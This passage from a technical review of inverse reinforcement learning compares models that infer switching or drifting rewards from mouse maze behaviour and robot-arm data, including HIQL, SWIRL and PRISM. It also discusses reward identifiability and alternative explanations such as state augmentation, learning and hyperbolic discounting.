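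P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′) q(s′)

where μ(s′) is a matching set of features for the next state and q(s′) is a probability distribution over states. If the reward is also a weighted sum of motifs, r = φ(s, a) · w, then the expected value of the next state is a weighted sum of the same motifs, and so is Q. The researchers can therefore fit weights u with Q = φ(s, a) · u directly to the animal's choices, and afterwards subtract the part that comes from the future:

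w(t) = u(t) − γ ∫ V(s′, t) μ(s′) q(s′) ds′

where V is the smooth maximum of Q over actions. This avoids solving the planning problem again after every adjustment of the reward, as DIRL must.

On a 3 by 3 grid with nine tasks, each with its own target cell, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. For the labyrinth, Wang and colleagues first used an existing algorithm to divide the mice's trajectories into water seeking, home seeking and exploration, then estimated one reward for each. The water-seeking reward peaked near the port and along the way to it, the home-seeking reward was concentrated around the cage, and the exploration reward was fairly even, with a dip near the port. The mice's true rewards are unknown, so as a rough check they compared the result with an idealised map that puts all the water reward at the port and all the home reward at the cage.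 The correlation was about 0.4. Most motifs served mainly one of the three kinds of behaviour, so there was little reuse across behaviours in this maze to make a shared set useful.

The equation for w(t) allows rewards to drift, but in both reward experiments t stands for a task, and the reward is constant within each task. Wang and colleagues did fit smoothly varying weights, with the same random-walk prior as DIRL, to another data set, in which software tracked eight points on the bodies of freely moving mice 30 times a second. These weights blend movements such as turning and grooming. They describe the policy rather than the reward, because computing V means summing over every possible action, which is impractical when actions are continuous velocities. The study therefore shows smooth change in how mice move, but it recovers rewards only after someone has divided the behaviour into kinds.

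The DIRL analysis left out learning, which may be better described as gradual change. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, a preprint from 1 October 2026, Jha, Shi and colleagues use one framework for rewards that switch and rewards that change gradually with experience. In mice hunting crickets, they found a small set of objectives that the animals switched between during a trial. In mice learning a labyrinth with cues, they tracked how the internal rewards changed as the animals learned. In both cases, the fitted models predicted held-out actions and generated long stretches of behaviour that reproduced key features of the animals' performance.

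## Discrete switching in animals and robots: HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM

Three models fitted to mouse behavior assume that the animal pursues one of a few fixed rewards at any moment and switches abruptly between them. The models differ mainly in what can make it switch.

| Model | The chance of a switch depends on | The reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| HIQL | The present intention | The present state and action |
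| SWIRL | The present intention and location | The present state and, optionally, earlier ones |
| PRISM | Everything recorded so far | The present state and action |

### HIQL: rewards from counted choices

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues introduced hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL) in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*. HIQL uses the hidden Markov model described earlier, and EM gives the probability q_t(k) that intention k was active at step t. The new part is that HIQL calculates the rewards directly from how often the animal took each action, whereas DIRL adjusts its reward maps by gradient ascent.

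Under a Boltzmann policy, the difference between two actions' Q values equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Let π̂(a | s) be the share of visits to state s on which the animal took action a. HIQL subtracts the part of each action's value that comes from the future:

μ(s, a) = log π̂(a | s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

With m actions, the reward then has to satisfy

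r(s, a) = μ(s, a) + (1/(m − 1)) Σ_{b ≠ a} [ r(s, b) − μ(s, b) ]

This means that r − μ for each action equals the average of r − μ over the other actions. That holds for every action only if r − μ is the same for all of them, so r(s, a) = μ(s, a) + c(s), where c(s) is a free constant for each state. The algorithm solves these equations by least squares, updates Q with the new rewards, and repeats until the values settle. To handle several intentions, it draws a random sample of the recorded steps for each intention k, including step t with probability q_t(k), and solves for the reward that explains the sample.

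In the water-or-home example, the reward difference is simply the log-odds of the animal's choices, with no search at all.

Once the values in HIQL's solver have settled, Q(s, a) equals log π̂(a | s) plus a constant, so the fitted policy reproduces the counted frequencies. HIQL can match any policy because it has a separate reward for every action in every state. The discount factor changes the rewards but not the predictions. A good test score therefore shows that the recording divides well into a few policies, but a model with no rewards could score just as well.

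### Steps or slopes

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues first compared HIQL with DIRL on a simulated agent crossing a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts out heading for a goal in the far corner. Each time it hits a barrier, it has a 30% chance of switching between this policy and one that returns to the start. At the eighth step it has a 50% chance of turning back. Given enough of the 1,024 trajectories, HIQL with two intentions predicted held-out behaviour almost as well as the agent's true policy, while DIRL gained little from a second map.

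The results for the recovered policies were more mixed. HIQL's state-value error was 5.6 for the goal policy and 6.4 for the policy of turning back. With a well-chosen σ, DIRL had an error of 3.0 for the goal policy but performed poorly on the policy of turning back.

They then applied HIQL to the same selected mouse trips that Ashwood and colleagues had used, and it again predicted held-out trips better. For the thirsty mice, it found a "thirsty" intention that leads straight to the water port and a "tired" one that leads back to the entrance. For the mice with free access to water, it found "exploring" and "tired" intentions. At each step, the exploring intention was more likely to switch to the tired one than to continue, so a spell of exploring would last less than two steps on average, which is hard to reconcile with a sustained wish to explore.

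Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues conclude from the gap in test scores that animals' intentions probably change in steps rather than smoothly. They also cite *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, *Nature Neuroscience*, 2022). That paper is good independent support for abrupt changes in behaviour, but a strategy is a rule for choosing, and a mouse could change its strategy while still wanting the same thing.

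Something other than switching accounts for part of the gap in test scores, because HIQL beat DIRL on the grid even when each had only one intention. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues credit the accuracy of their solver. Another likely reason is that HIQL is more flexible, since DIRL's reward depends only on location. On the 25-cell grid, one DIRL map has 25 numbers to explain five actions per cell, while one HIQL intention has 125.

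DIRL also gives every trajectory the same weights at the same step, whereas HIQL infers the active intention separately for each trajectory. On the grid, different runs meet barriers at different steps, so sharing weights across runs puts DIRL at a disadvantage whether the changes are abrupt or gradual. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues tried to help DIRL by raising σ from 0.01 to 10, which permits larger jumps in the weights, but it made little difference. We would expect this, because a jump in shared weights helps only if most of the runs switch at the same step.

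In HIQL's analysis of the thirsty mice, the probability of the thirsty intention falls gradually when averaged over all 200 trips. Abrupt drops at different moments would average into the same slope, as with DIRL's pooled weights, so we can't infer from the curve what happened in any single trip.

A single short trip could hardly show whether the reward changes gradually or abruptly. Suppose the imaginary animal's x slides steadily from +2 to −2. The best description with one abrupt step, from about +0.9 to −0.9, lowers the log-likelihood by only about 0.03 per choice. That difference favours the slide by roughly 20 to 1 over 100 choices, but by only about 2 to 1 over 20 choices, the average length of the selected trips. Many trips together could decide the question, but a fair test would fit a smooth model to each trip with its own timing and give both models equally flexible rewards, and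 the HIQL comparison does neither.

Steps still seem to describe these trips better, mainly because the port stops giving water as soon as the mouse drinks. The comparison has little bearing on slower changes, such as thirst over a whole night or the effects of learning.

### Three strategies for one drink

HIQL's third test used a task in which nine thirsty mice chose between two water spouts over 64 sessions. Only one spout gave water at a time. Once a mouse had completed at least 20 trials and chosen correctly on 75% of the last 15, the water moved to the other spout.

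The mouse's location says nothing useful here, so the researchers used state augmentation. Each state records which side the mouse chose on recent trials and whether it got water. Three trials of history, or 64 possible states, gave the best predictions on held-out sessions. Longer histories overfitted. Several intentions predicted the choices much better than one, and the researchers settled on three:

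| Intention | After getting water | After an error | Share of choices correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stays | Switches | 0.86 |
| Disengaged | Stays | Chooses at random | 0.64 |
| Exploration | Switches | Switches | 0.56 |

The overall share of correct choices was 0.74. Exploration appeared mostly at the start of a block, just after the water had moved, and lasted only a few trials.

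The differences in accuracy follow almost automatically from how the intentions are defined. The correct spout always gives water, so a mouse that stays after a success and switches after an error is right on every trial except the first after the water moves. Nearly every error is therefore a departure from the exploitation strategy, and the model will tend to assign errors to the other two intentions. This means the 0.86 figure reflects how the model sorts trials more than it shows that the sorting is correct.

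The more a mouse exploited during the last trials of one block, the more it tended to explore at the start of the next. This fits the researchers' view that exploration is a deliberate response by an engaged animal, while the disengaged intention is more passive.

HIQL assigns a separate reward function to each of the three intentions, but the mice presumably wanted water under all of them. They more likely changed how they looked for the water than how much they wanted it. The word "intention" therefore covers changes in how an animal pursues a goal as well as changes in what it wants.

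### SWIRL: where the animal is and where it has been

HIQL's probability of switching between intentions is the same everywhere in the maze, although a mouse that has just reached the water has an obvious reason to change its goal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues introduce SWIRL (switching IRL), which lets this probability depend on the animal's location, as Nguyen and colleagues had done for taxis. SWIRL also lets the reward within an intention depend on the last L states instead of only the current one.

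The two changes give four versions of the model, which the researchers compared on each data set:

| | Reward depends on the present state | Reward depends on the present and previous states |
|---|---|---|
| Switching ignores location | I-1 (HIQL's assumptions) | I-2 |
| Switching depends on location | S-1 (Nguyen and colleagues' assumptions) | S-2 |

All four versions use the same fitting procedure, so this comparison isolates the effect of their assumptions much better than the one between HIQL and DIRL. The procedure alternates the forward and backward passes with gradient steps on the rewards, and finds each intention's policy with the soft Bellman equation. Fitting S-2 took 15 to 30 minutes on a GPU.

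Ke and colleagues began with a simulated 5 by 5 grid. Under one intention, the agent gets a reward at home. Under the other, it gets a reward for arriving at the water or leaving it, but none for staying there. It is more likely to switch to the home intention after visiting the water, and back again after reaching home. From 200 recordings of 500 steps, only S-2 recovered the rewards accurately, which is unsurprising because the simulated agent followed S-2's assumptions exactly. More usefully, both versions with location-dependent switching divided held-out recordings reliably between the two intentions, while the others were less accurate and more variable. S-2 still worked reasonably well after the researchers scrambled 30% of the states and actions in the training data.

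In the labyrinth, Ke and colleagues avoided the heavy data selection that DIRL needed. They cut the thirsty mice's records into 238 sequences of 500 steps that include wandering as well as direct trips to the water port. With three intentions, S-2 learned separate rewards for water, home and exploring. Both location-dependent switching and history-dependent rewards improved predictions on the held-out fifth of the sequences.

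The segments from S-2 also made more sense. In an example from the held-out data, water segments consistently ended near a visit to the port, and home segments typically ended with a visit to the entrance. The other versions produced water segments with no visit to the port, and many rapid switches. The researchers had not given the model the port's location, so the match between water segments and port visits is some evidence that the segments are meaningful.

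The inferred rewards also depended on history. In the explore intention, on a scale from 0 to 1, arriving at the port was worth 0.7. For a mouse already there, leaving was worth 1.0 and staying 0.4. Ke and colleagues connect this with the port's 90-second pause. The explanation is plausible, but a memory of two locations can only record that the mouse was at the port on the previous step, not whether it drank a minute ago.

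A memory of the previous location also indicates which way the mouse is heading, so some of S-2's advantage may come from turning habits. Rosenberg and colleagues had used these habits to predict the mice's paths without any rewards. Versions with a memory of three or four locations predicted still better, though they divided the recordings into almost the same segments. The only single-intention model in the comparison had no memory, so the result doesn't show how much of the behaviour a fixed reward with memory could explain.

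### Inferred rewards and dopamine

Most of these studies have no independent measure of what the animal found rewarding. Ke and colleagues used recordings that come close to providing one. Markowitz and colleagues (2023) had filmed mice wandering in an empty arena and measured dopamine in part of the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward. Software had already divided the mice's behaviour into "syllables", short movements such as sniffing, grooming or pausing.

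In SWIRL, the current syllable is the state and the next syllable is the action. The researchers kept the nine most common syllables, merged repeats, and analysed 159 sequences of 300 syllables each. They chose a model with five intentions. The inferred rewards for two of these intentions correlated with average dopamine levels at 0.40 and 0.48, the highest values among the five. A correlation of 0.48 means the rewards account for about 23% of the variation in dopamine.

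*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analysed 159 sequences from the same source, with ten syllables. Its method infers a distribution of possible rewards rather than a single number for each. Inferred and measured average rewards had a correlation of about 0.3, and the two distributions were reasonably similar. Two methods have now found a moderate association, but in the same mice, so the second result is only a partial replication.

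The association could also have a simpler explanation. If dopamine is higher around transitions that mice make often, an inferred reward would correlate with it because the reward reflects how frequent those transitions are. A useful control would correlate dopamine with the transition frequencies. The case for rewards would be stronger if they predicted dopamine better than the frequencies did.

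Giving the model memory of the previous syllable made predictions worse here, although memory had improved them in the maze. Ke and colleagues attribute this to the data preparation, which dropped rare syllables and merged repeats, so the "previous" syllable may have ended a moment ago or much earlier. They also suggest that the behaviour may depend only on the present syllable. Location-dependent switching, with the present syllable as the location, still helped.

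All four versions of SWIRL also predicted the next syllable better than two standard hidden Markov models that have no rewards. Ke and colleagues take this as evidence that learning rewards helps. But in this task each action fully determines the next state, and they show that SWIRL then has the same form as the simpler of those models. A reward for every pair of syllables can produce any set of transition probabilities. If the models can represent the same behaviour, the advantage probably comes from how SWIRL was fitted, perhaps because its procedure avoids extreme estimates.

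Two intentions that strongly reward pausing became more common later in the recordings, which agrees with Markowitz and colleagues' earlier report that these mice slow down over time.

### PRISM: a learned memory

SWIRL's memory has a fixed length, and lengthening it quickly increases the computation needed. With two locations, the 127-node maze has 127², or 16,129, possible combinations, though only about 250 of them are moves between neighbouring nodes, so the problem is less severe in practice at first. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) introduces PRISM, which replaces the fixed memory with a recurrent neural network that updates an internal summary of the recording at every step.

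At step t the network outputs a weight g_t(k) for each intention, and the weights sum to 1. PRISM combines them with how well each intention's policy explains the recorded action:

q_t(k) = g_t(k) π_k(a_t | s_t) / Σ_j g_t(j) π_j(a_t | s_t)

Fitting alternates between three operations:

1. Calculate q_t(k) for every step from the current network and rewards.
2. Train the network so that its weights g_t(k) move closer to q_t(k). In the labyrinth, two penalties also discourage abrupt changes in the weights from one step to the next.
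3. Recalculate each reward with HIQL's closed-form solver, counting each step in proportion to q_t(k).

The model no longer needs a transition matrix or forward and backward passes, because the network's summary contains all the information about earlier steps. Fitting the whole model to the labyrinth data took about five minutes on a laptop's graphics processor.

Sheng and colleagues tested the memory on a version of HIQL's grid in which frustration builds up. Each encounter with a barrier adds 1 to a hidden counter c, and the chance of switching policy is 0.15c, capped at 0.9. The counter returns to zero after a switch. A hidden Markov model with two intentions cannot represent this, because its chance of switching doesn't depend on how many barriers the agent has met. PRISM gave the highest test log-likelihood, with HIQL close behind, and in an example run its probabilities followed the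 rising counter. The table gives the error in state values (lower is better).

| Method | Intentions | Error, goal policy | Error, turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL | 2 | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Closed-form solver | 1 | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 1 | 5.32 | 6.67 |

Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM has the lowest error under both intentions, but the closed-form solver with a single reward had a lower error on the goal policy. The last two rows are also relevant to the dispute over steps. Neither method in those rows allows switching, yet their errors on the goal policy differ by more than 3. The choice of solver and reward mattered far more there than the second intention did.

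### When the input includes the answer

On the 238 labyrinth sequences, PRISM's test log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL's S-2. If these are natural logarithms per step, as their size suggests, PRISM assigned the recorded actions a typical probability of about 0.52, and S-2 about 0.48.

The two figures may not measure the same thing. For this data set, the PRISM network takes the current state and action as input before it outputs the weights for that step, so it could give most weight to whichever intention best explains the action it was given.

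As an extreme example, suppose the imaginary animal tosses a coin before every choice, so no valid prediction can achieve a log-loss below 1 bit per choice. A network that reads the present choice could use two intentions, x = +5 and x = −5, and select the first for every visit to the water and the second for every visit home. Each choice would then get a probability of 0.993, for a log-loss of about 0.01 bits. But the probabilities for the two options would add up to nearly 2, so these are not valid predictions.

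SWIRL's score does not have this problem because Ke and colleagues calculate it from the forward pass, which predicts each action before using it to update the intentions. Sheng and colleagues give no formula for PRISM's score. The natural calculation would be to sum g_t(k) π_k(a_t | s_t) over the intentions. That score would include information about the action being predicted, unless they withheld the action from the network at test time.

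Several details suggest that any inflation of PRISM's score is limited in the labyrinth. The two penalties discourage the network from changing intentions with every action. A variant that used a transformer instead of a recurrent network also read the present action, yet with three intentions it scored −0.87, the same as a model with one intention, though its training may have failed. Sheng and colleagues also mention preliminary tests of a version whose intentions depend on the previous step's information, which reached a comparable log-likelihood with less interpretable rewards. That result would be reassuring if they scored this version on predictions made without seeing the action being predicted. The claim that PRISM predicts mice better than SWIRL needs to be retested with a network that sees actions only up to the previous step.

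The reward maps depend less on this question. PRISM found water, home and exploring intentions, which agree with SWIRL's. With the penalties on, its segments also tended to end at visits to the port or the entrance.

### From mice to a robot arm

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. They describe this as the first use of an IRL model with several intentions on a large robotic data set.

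The solver needs a finite list of states and actions, so the researchers used a pretrained vision network to turn each camera image into a list of numbers, then clustered the images into 2,048 groups and the arm's movements into 32. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into phases that the researchers named "approach or depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle". The boundaries were sharp and looked consistent across objects and surroundings.

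The network's use of the present action is a bigger concern for the robot data than for the labyrinth. Sheng and colleagues switched off both penalties for the robot data, and some of the phases are close to descriptions of a single movement. The network can label a step as a grasp because the gripper is closing, without inferring the operator's goals. The researchers also named the phases after looking at the results, and did not compare the segments with phases labelled in advance.

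Even if the phases are right, the operator's goal may not have changed between them. Someone who moves a cup across a table reaches for it, grasps it and carries it, all to achieve one outcome. PRISM describes this as a sequence of separate rewards, which could be useful for teaching a robot the individual skills. But an observer would have to look at the whole sequence to learn why the person moved the cup.

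### How many intentions?

All three papers leave the number of intentions to the researcher, and they combine measures of fit with judgements about what makes sense.

| Data | Model | What the fit favoured | Number chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth, 200 short trips | HIQL | 2 | 2 |
| Two water spouts | HIQL | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Labyrinth, 238 long sequences | SWIRL | 4 | 3 |
| Spontaneous behaviour | SWIRL | 5 | 5 |
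| Labyrinth, 238 long sequences | PRISM | Still improving at 6 | 3 |
| Robot arm | PRISM | Still improving at 6 | 4 |

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues chose the number of intentions using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises every extra parameter. With 127 locations and four actions, each added intention has 508 rewards. If each reward counts as a parameter, the penalty for a data set of about 4,000 decisions is roughly 2,100 units of log-likelihood, or half a unit per decision. An added intention would have to be very distinct to improve the score, so the result of two intentions may reflect the small data set as much as the mice's behaviour. For the water spouts, the criterion did not clearly separate two intentions from three, and the researchers chose three for its biological interpretation. They defend setting the number by hand because it lets researchers decide how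 fine a distinction to study.

Ke and colleagues used held-out log-likelihood to compare different numbers of intentions. They describe three as the best fit for the labyrinth, although their appendix shows that S-2's log-likelihood kept improving up to four. The fourth intention mostly split exploring into two parts with similar rewards, so they kept three for simplicity.

In the labyrinth, PRISM's score keeps improving as intentions are added, but by less each time, from −0.65 with three to −0.59 with four, −0.55 with five and −0.52 with six, although Sheng and colleagues say the gains level off from four onwards. They chose three because the task has two obvious goals, water and home, which leaves exploring as the third intention, and because SWIRL's main results also use three. For the robot arm, the score improved from −1.81 with two intentions to −0.82 with six. They chose four because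 additional intentions picked out brief gripper adjustments that they could not interpret.

If PRISM's score uses the current action, it is a poor guide to the number of intentions. Each extra intention gives the network another policy to select after receiving the action, so the score could keep improving even if the animal or operator had only one goal.

The intentions found also depend on the data. HIQL found no exploring intention in thirsty mice, but its 200 trips were mostly direct walks to the port and left out most of the exploring. SWIRL and PRISM found one in the longer sequences, and Jha and colleagues had found one when they fitted each mouse separately. In half of Jha and colleagues' mice, and in SWIRL with four intentions, exploring split into more than one intention. All of these analyses of thirsty mice found rewards for water and home, but the number of exploring intentions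 depends largely on when the researchers stop adding intentions.

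## Whether the reward changed or something else did

A single fixed reward could also explain why a thirsty mouse walks to the water and then home, if the state includes more than the mouse's location. A fixed reward with an expanded state could likewise explain any behavior that a time-varying reward explains.

### Moving the change into the state

Let r_t(s) be any time-varying reward. Define a larger state (s, t), which holds both the location and the step number, and a new reward function

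R(s, t) = r_t(s)

The location changes as before, and the clock goes from t to t + 1 whatever the agent does. R is a single function of the larger state, so it is a fixed reward by definition. Adding thirst to the state works the same way.

Any time-varying reward r_t can be written as a fixed reward by including the time step in the state, so the claim that a reward is fixed is meaningful only once the state is specified. Behaviour can be evidence against a fixed reward that depends on location alone, but a single recording can hardly be evidence against one that depends on both location and time, because each time step occurs only once.

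Adding thirst to the state gives a model two predictions that adding only a clock does not. If an animal is equally thirsty on Monday and Thursday, the model predicts the same x on both days. It also predicts that a drink before the recording starts will lower x from the first choice onward.

Augmentation can also change how the agent plans. In the larger problem, the Bellman equation includes the value of (s′, t + 1), calculated with the reward that will apply there, so an agent that plans this way knows what its reward will be later.

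### One drop every 90 seconds

Sheng and colleagues call the labyrinth's reward non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the past as well as the present state, because the port pauses for 90 seconds after each drop. That is correct if the state is only the mouse's location. If the state also includes a timer that counts down from 90 to 0 after each drop, the reward is fixed, with a drop at the port when the timer is at 0 and nothing otherwise. With one-second steps, the model has 127 × 91 = 11,557 states instead of 127.

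A fixed reward on these states can explain both halves of a trip. Suppose the mouse gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends at home and w for a drop of water, and doesn't discount. The port is six moves from home, so the mouse misses 11 steps at home on a round trip, ignoring the time it takes to drink. If w is more than 11, the best plan is to walk to the port, drink once and go straight back. The rewards for water and home stay the same throughout, but in a model that includes only the mouse's location, the reward would appear to switch from water to home at the port.

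*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* instead attributes the return to the mice having obtained enough water. Satiety would also be a variable missing from the state, but the two explanations predict different behavior if the port refills at once. A mouse that leaves because the port is empty should then stay, while a mouse that has had enough should still leave. The mouse can't see the timer either, so the relevant variable would be its estimate of when the next drop is due.

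### Rewards with a memory

Topper and colleagues infer memories of this kind from behaviour. They represent the reward as a reward machine, which has a small number of memory states. Each observation can move the machine to a different memory state, and the reward depends on the current memory state and the observation. Two memory states would be enough for the mouse, "has not drunk" and "has drunk". In "has not drunk", arriving at the port is rewarded and moves the machine to "has drunk", where arriving home is rewarded and moves it back.

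Pairing the memory state with the location gives an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward. A switching model would describe the two memory states as two intentions. But the agent with the reward machine knows what will cause the switch and plans for it, whereas the agents in HIQL and SWIRL do not.

Topper and colleagues score a candidate machine by replaying every demonstration through it to find the memory state at each step, then calculating the Boltzmann probability of the expert's choices in the enlarged MDP. They use a random search to look for the machine with the highest posterior probability, accepting worse candidates less often as the search proceeds. The prior assigns higher probability to machines in which most observations give no reward and leave the memory unchanged.

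They tested the method on three gridworlds, with simulated experts who made occasional errors.

| Task | Memory states | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge, after drying off if wet | 3 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Take coffee to the office | 3 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Choose between weak and strong coffee | 4 | 300 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner can beat the expert because it optimises the inferred reward without the expert's errors. These scores show that the inferred machines lead to good behaviour, but a machine could do that without matching the true one in every detail.

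The researchers also supplied the number of memory states and the possible reward values. With n memory states, m kinds of observation and g reward values, there are (ng)^(nm) possible machines, including duplicates. For the mouse, with three kinds of observation (port, home and elsewhere) and rewards of 0 or 1, two memory states give 4,096 machines. An exact 90-second timer needs 91 memory states, which give about 10⁶¹⁷ machines. This makes a long wait very hard to discover by this kind of search, even though it is easy to write into a reward by hand.

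### An agent that is still learning

An animal's choices can also change because it is learning how to get what it wants. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, infer a fixed reward from an agent whose policy is still improving. They assume that it learns by REINFORCE, a standard rule that adjusts the policy's parameters θ after each action:

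θ_t+1 = θ_t + η γᵗ R(s_t+1) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t, θ_t)

Here η is the learning rate. The rule makes an action more likely when a positive reward follows it, and the adjustment is proportional to the reward.

Suppose the imaginary animal always gets a reward of 1 from water and 0 from home, starts with no preference, and learns with η = 0.1 and no discounting. Let θ be the log-odds of choosing water, and p the probability. Each visit to the water raises θ by 0.1(1 − p), and visits home leave it unchanged. On average, θ reaches about 1 after 44 choices and about 2 after 113. An observer who treated the log-odds as a reward, as the earlier models do, would report that the animal's interest in water grew from 0 to 2.

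Sivakumar and colleagues instead infer the reward from changes in the policy. In this example, dividing each increase in θ by 0.1(1 − p) gives 1 every time, which is the true reward. A real observer cannot see θ, so they divide the record of learning into bundles of B consecutive trajectories and fit one policy to each bundle. They then train a neural network to find the rewards that would produce the changes between bundles.

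The size of the bundles involves a trade-off. With high probability, the average squared error in estimating the first policy of a bundle is at most

4γ(B − 1)ε / (1 − γ) + 4 log(|Π|/δ) / (BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

where ε limits how much the policy changes from one trajectory to the next, T is the length of a trajectory, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ sets the confidence level. The middle term falls as bundles grow, because each contains more data. The other two rise, because a large bundle mixes policies from different stages of learning. If the agent has stopped learning, ε is 0 and larger bundles always help.

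The method requires the learning rule and the learning rate, and nobody knows either for a mouse. It also has the opposite weakness to DIRL. If an animal that already knew the maze became thirstier, the method would model the change in the animal's choices as learning, because the method's reward is fixed.

### Random payments

The reward can vary even when nothing about the agent changes. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the reward for each state and action as a random draw from a fixed distribution. This distribution describes variation in the reward itself, not the observer's uncertainty about it. For example, a robot handling a fragile object may get different results from the same movement because the contact differs slightly each time.

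To learn more than the average reward, the method compares whole distributions of returns, where a return is the total discounted reward from one run. It looks for rewards under which the expert is no more likely than the learner to end up with a return of z or less, for any z. It measures violations by

∫ [ F_E(z) − F_π(z) ]₊ dz

where F_E(z) and F_π(z) are the probabilities that the expert and the learner get at most z, and the subscript + means that negative differences count as zero. Two rewards with the same average can therefore score differently if one is riskier.

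Suppose going to the water gives a reward of +2 or −2 with equal probability, home gives 0, and the animal learns which reward it gets only after it arrives. If it cares only about the average, it will choose each place half the time. A cautious animal will tend to stay home. In both cases its policy depends only on its present state, so repeated choices in the same state should not come in runs. The recording in which thirst ends halfway has far fewer switches between water and home than such a policy would produce, so random rewards cannot explain it.

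When an animal's thirst varies at random from choice to choice, its recorded choices look like coin tosses. The choices alone therefore cannot distinguish an animal that feels its thirst before choosing from one that learns its reward only afterwards.

### Temptation near the goal

A person who sets out for one place and ends up in another may have wanted the same things all along. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) explains such cases by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. As someone approaches two rewards, the discounted value of the nearer one grows by a larger factor, so the person's preference can reverse on the way. With exponential discounting, each step closer multiplies both values by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

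Suppose k = 1, a doughnut shop is worth 2, and a vegetarian café further along the road is worth 3. The table gives their discounted values at two points on the walk.

| Position | Doughnut shop | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2/(1 + 4) = 0.40 | 3/(1 + 6) = 0.43 |
| Three steps later | 2/(1 + 1) = 1.00 | 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75 |

The walker heads for the café and then turns into the doughnut shop. A model with switching rewards would infer that the walker's intention changed on the way, although the utilities of the two places stayed the same.

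Whether the walker foresees this matters. Evans and colleagues write the expected utility of an action as

EU_s,d(a) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[ EU_s′,d+1(a′) ]

where d is the delay from the moment of planning. A naive agent predicts its next action a′ as though it will still discount from today, with delay d + 1. A sophisticated agent predicts a′ with the delay reset to 0, which is how it will actually choose when the time comes. The naive walker takes the short route and gives in. The sophisticated walker may take a longer route to avoid passing the shop.

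Evans and colleagues use a Bayesian model to infer the agent's utilities, discount rate k, noise level and type together. In one example, an agent eats at the doughnut shop twice and goes to the café once, by the longer route. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A model without inconsistent discounting infers a preference for doughnuts and attributes the café visit to noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54% (±7 points) thought the agent preferred the café.

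In another experiment, 120 people knew that the agent was familiar with the area and had chosen the café before. They rated explanations based on temptation highest. People without that information more often suggested that the agent didn't know a nearer shop was open, or liked one shop better. A change of reward, a false belief or a bias can each explain the same path, and even people with everyday experience of all three need background information to choose between them.

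### Every policy fits many rewards

Even perfect knowledge of the policy would leave the reward undetermined. The soft Bellman recursion gives log π_t(a | s) = Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s). Replacing Q_t with the immediate reward plus the discounted future value, and rearranging, gives

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + V_t(s) − γ E[ V_t+1(s′) ]

A reward is usually taken to determine V and π. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that the equation also works in reverse. For any policy sequence that gives every action a positive probability, and any choice of numbers for V_t(s) with V_T = 0 after the last step, the formula gives a reward for which that policy is optimal.

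The proof works backwards from the last step, where Q equals the reward, which is log π + V. The soft value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over actions, and this equals the chosen V because the probabilities sum to 1. At the step before, adding γ E[V_t+1] to the reward cancels the last term of the formula, so Q is again log π + V. The same argument applies to each earlier step.

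The choice of V can make the reward change over time without changing the behaviour. Suppose an animal goes to the water or home with probability ½ each at every step, and γ = 1. If V is 0 everywhere, every action has the same reward at every step, so the animal is indifferent. Now set V to 3 for being at the water at step 2, and leave it at 0 otherwise. The formula subtracts 3 from the reward for going to the water at step 1 and adds 3 to the reward for any action the animal takes there at step 2. These cancel, so the behaviour is exactly the same, but the reward changes between steps 1 and 2 and again between steps 2 and 3.

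These two rewards predict different behaviour in a new environment. If an attempt to reach the water at step 1 fails half the time and leaves the animal at home, the indifferent animal still tries with probability 0.5. The other animal receives the full penalty for trying but has only half a chance of the reward that offsets it, so it tries with probability 0.18.

With 127 places, 4 actions and 20 steps, a time-varying reward has 10,160 unknown numbers. The policy supplies only 7,620, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The other 2,540 are the values of V, which can be chosen freely. An unrestricted time-varying reward can therefore fit any behaviour, so a good fit is almost no evidence about whether the reward changed.

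Requiring the reward to stay fixed removes most of this freedom, because 508 numbers must now account for all 7,620. For most sequences of policies, no fixed reward can do this. Cao and colleagues prove that when a fixed reward does exist and the value at the end is known, the policy can determine the reward up to a constant. This requires that the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps, and that its possible routes differ enough in how long they spend in each state. In a deterministic maze where the agent can stay at its starting point and reach any place within d moves, d + 1 steps are enough.

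Failing to find a fixed reward therefore rules one out for the chosen state, but finding one does not prove that the reward was fixed, because many changing rewards would fit equally well.

### Preferring few switches or few maps

Shehab and colleagues narrow the choice by looking for the simplest time-varying reward that satisfies the formula. Their first prior is that the reward rarely changes, so they look for the reward with the fewest switches, as described earlier. This rules out the toll and refund above, because a reward with no switches explains the same behaviour.

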